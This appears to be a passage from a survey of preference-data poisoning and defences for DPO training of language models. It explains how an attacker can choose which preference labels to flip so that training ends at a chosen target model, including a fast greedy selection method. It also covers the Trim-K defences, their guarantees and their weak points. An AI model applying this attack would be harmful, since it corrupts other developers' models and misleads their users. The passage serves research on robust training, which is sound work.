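FA-DPO raises preference accuracy by 5 to 15 points over plain DPO. The gain in win rate ranges from 2 points for Llama to 53 for Pythia on HH_Golden. In that dataset, the preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, so a flipped pair teaches the model to write in a recognisably different style.

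Label smoothing, the worst method in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, does much better here. Its win rate for Pythia on UltraFeedback is 66.1 percent, less than a point below FA-DPO's, although its accuracy is only 59.0 percent. When the noise rate on the same data rises from 20 to 40 percent, plain DPO's accuracy falls to 51.9 percent, close to guessing, but its win rate rises to 64.4 percent. Since the flips depended partly on length, they may have changed how long the model's responses were, and judges may reward that change regardless of quality.

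The test also suits FA-DPO unusually well, because a logistic model generated the flips and FA-DPO uses another logistic model to estimate their probabilities. Even when Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the lengths of the responses, it recovered the flip probabilities closely. An attacker would have no reason to choose flips that a simple formula based on length can predict.

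### Which pairs an attacker would flip

Attackers can choose flips more efficiently for some preference models than for image classifiers, where they need a surrogate network or repeated retraining. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies log-linear DPO, a simplified form of DPO. A fixed function ψ turns each prompt x and response y into a list of features, and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where θ contains the trained parameters.

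Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. With the original label, the gradient of the loss is −β(1 − p)v, where p is again the probability that the model gives to that label. After a flip it is βpv. The change is

βpv + β(1 − p)v = βv,

which doesn't depend on p or θ. If the model is 90 percent confident of the original label, the flip removes a push of 0.1 and adds an opposite push of 0.9. If it is 50 percent confident, the flip removes 0.5 and adds 0.5. Either way, the total change is 1 times βv.

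An attacker with a target model can therefore plan the whole attack before training. The attacker computes the gradient of the clean loss at the target's parameters and looks for flips whose gradient shifts add up to its negative. After those flips, the gradient at the target is zero, and because the regularised loss has a single minimum, training ends at the target.

Suppose there are two features, β is 1 and the shifts have to add up to (3, 1). The available pairs would give shifts of (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, −1). Flipping the first two pairs produces the target exactly. The best pairs to flip are thus those whose responses differ a lot, and in a direction that helps the attacker. If no feature list is longer than 1, no shift is longer than 2β, so the attacker needs at least

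(length of the required shift) / 2β

flips. In the example, the required shift has a length of 3.16, so one flip can't be enough.

Finding the smallest suitable set among many pairs is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues developed a slow method based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and a fast greedy method. The greedy method repeatedly picks the pair whose shift points most nearly along the same line as what remains of the target. It provably finds the right pairs if there are few of them and the shifts of different pairs point in different enough directions.

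They tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model that they did not train further. In a case with 50 candidate pairs, they picked seven flips at random and defined the target as the model those flips would produce. Both methods found the same seven flips, the greedy one in about 0.14 milliseconds. After retraining, the poisoned model's response probabilities were about 19 times as far from the clean model's (a distance of 0.224) as from the target's (0.012).

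The experiment shows that an attacker can find suitable flips quickly when they exist. It doesn't show how much damage seven flips could do, because the target came from random flips, not from something an attacker would want, and nobody judged the responses. Some targets may be impossible to reach by flipping labels in a given dataset, since the attacker can't add new pairs.

For a full language model, the shift also depends on the current parameters, because training changes the features. An attacker can still calculate the shifts at the target parameters and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. But the loss may have other low points, and training may end at one of them instead.

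### Trimming the pairs that could do most harm

The same three researchers published a defence in October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). They assume that the defender knows an upper limit K on the number of flips, but not which labels are wrong. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest. Flipping a label reverses v without changing its length, so an attacker who changes only labels can't affect which pairs the method deletes. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

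The guarantee limits how far the gradient on the trimmed, poisoned data can be from the gradient on the full, correct data. If N is the number of pairs, S the sum of the K largest shifts and δ the largest shift that remains, the distance is at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term covers the information lost by deleting pairs, and the second covers the flips that survive. The limit holds for any choice of up to K flips, including flips placed just below the cut-off by an attacker who knows the rule. A further theorem uses this limit to bound how much the trained parameters can differ from those of plain DPO on clean data, assuming a log-linear model and training that stays within a bounded region. The guarantee does not apply if there are more than K flips.

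The formula doesn't prove that trimming beats doing nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, K is 1,000, the 1,000 largest shifts average 1.5 and the largest remaining shift is 1. The limit for Trim-K is then 0.36. Without any defence, 1,000 flips can move the gradient by at most S/N, or 0.15, which is always below the formula's limit for Trim-K. Trimming has an advantage only if the deleted pairs would have pushed the model in much the same direction as the rest. Little information is then lost, and the limit could be as low as 0.11. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

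They tested the defence on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean model's response probabilities and the poisoned model's, which is zero if the two are identical, instead of using a judge. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because the attacker flips the kind of pair that Trim-K deletes.

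The defence did much less against the researchers' own greedy attack, which chooses pairs by the direction as well as the size of their shifts. All the methods in that test penalised moving away from the reference model. Trimming reduced the divergence by at most 9 percent, from 0.130 to 0.123 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 with Trim-K.

In further tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty stayed closer to the clean model than plain DPO did when 20 to 30 percent of the labels were flipped. At lower noise rates, these versions could distort the model more than the attack did, because of the penalty and the pairs they deleted or down-weighted.
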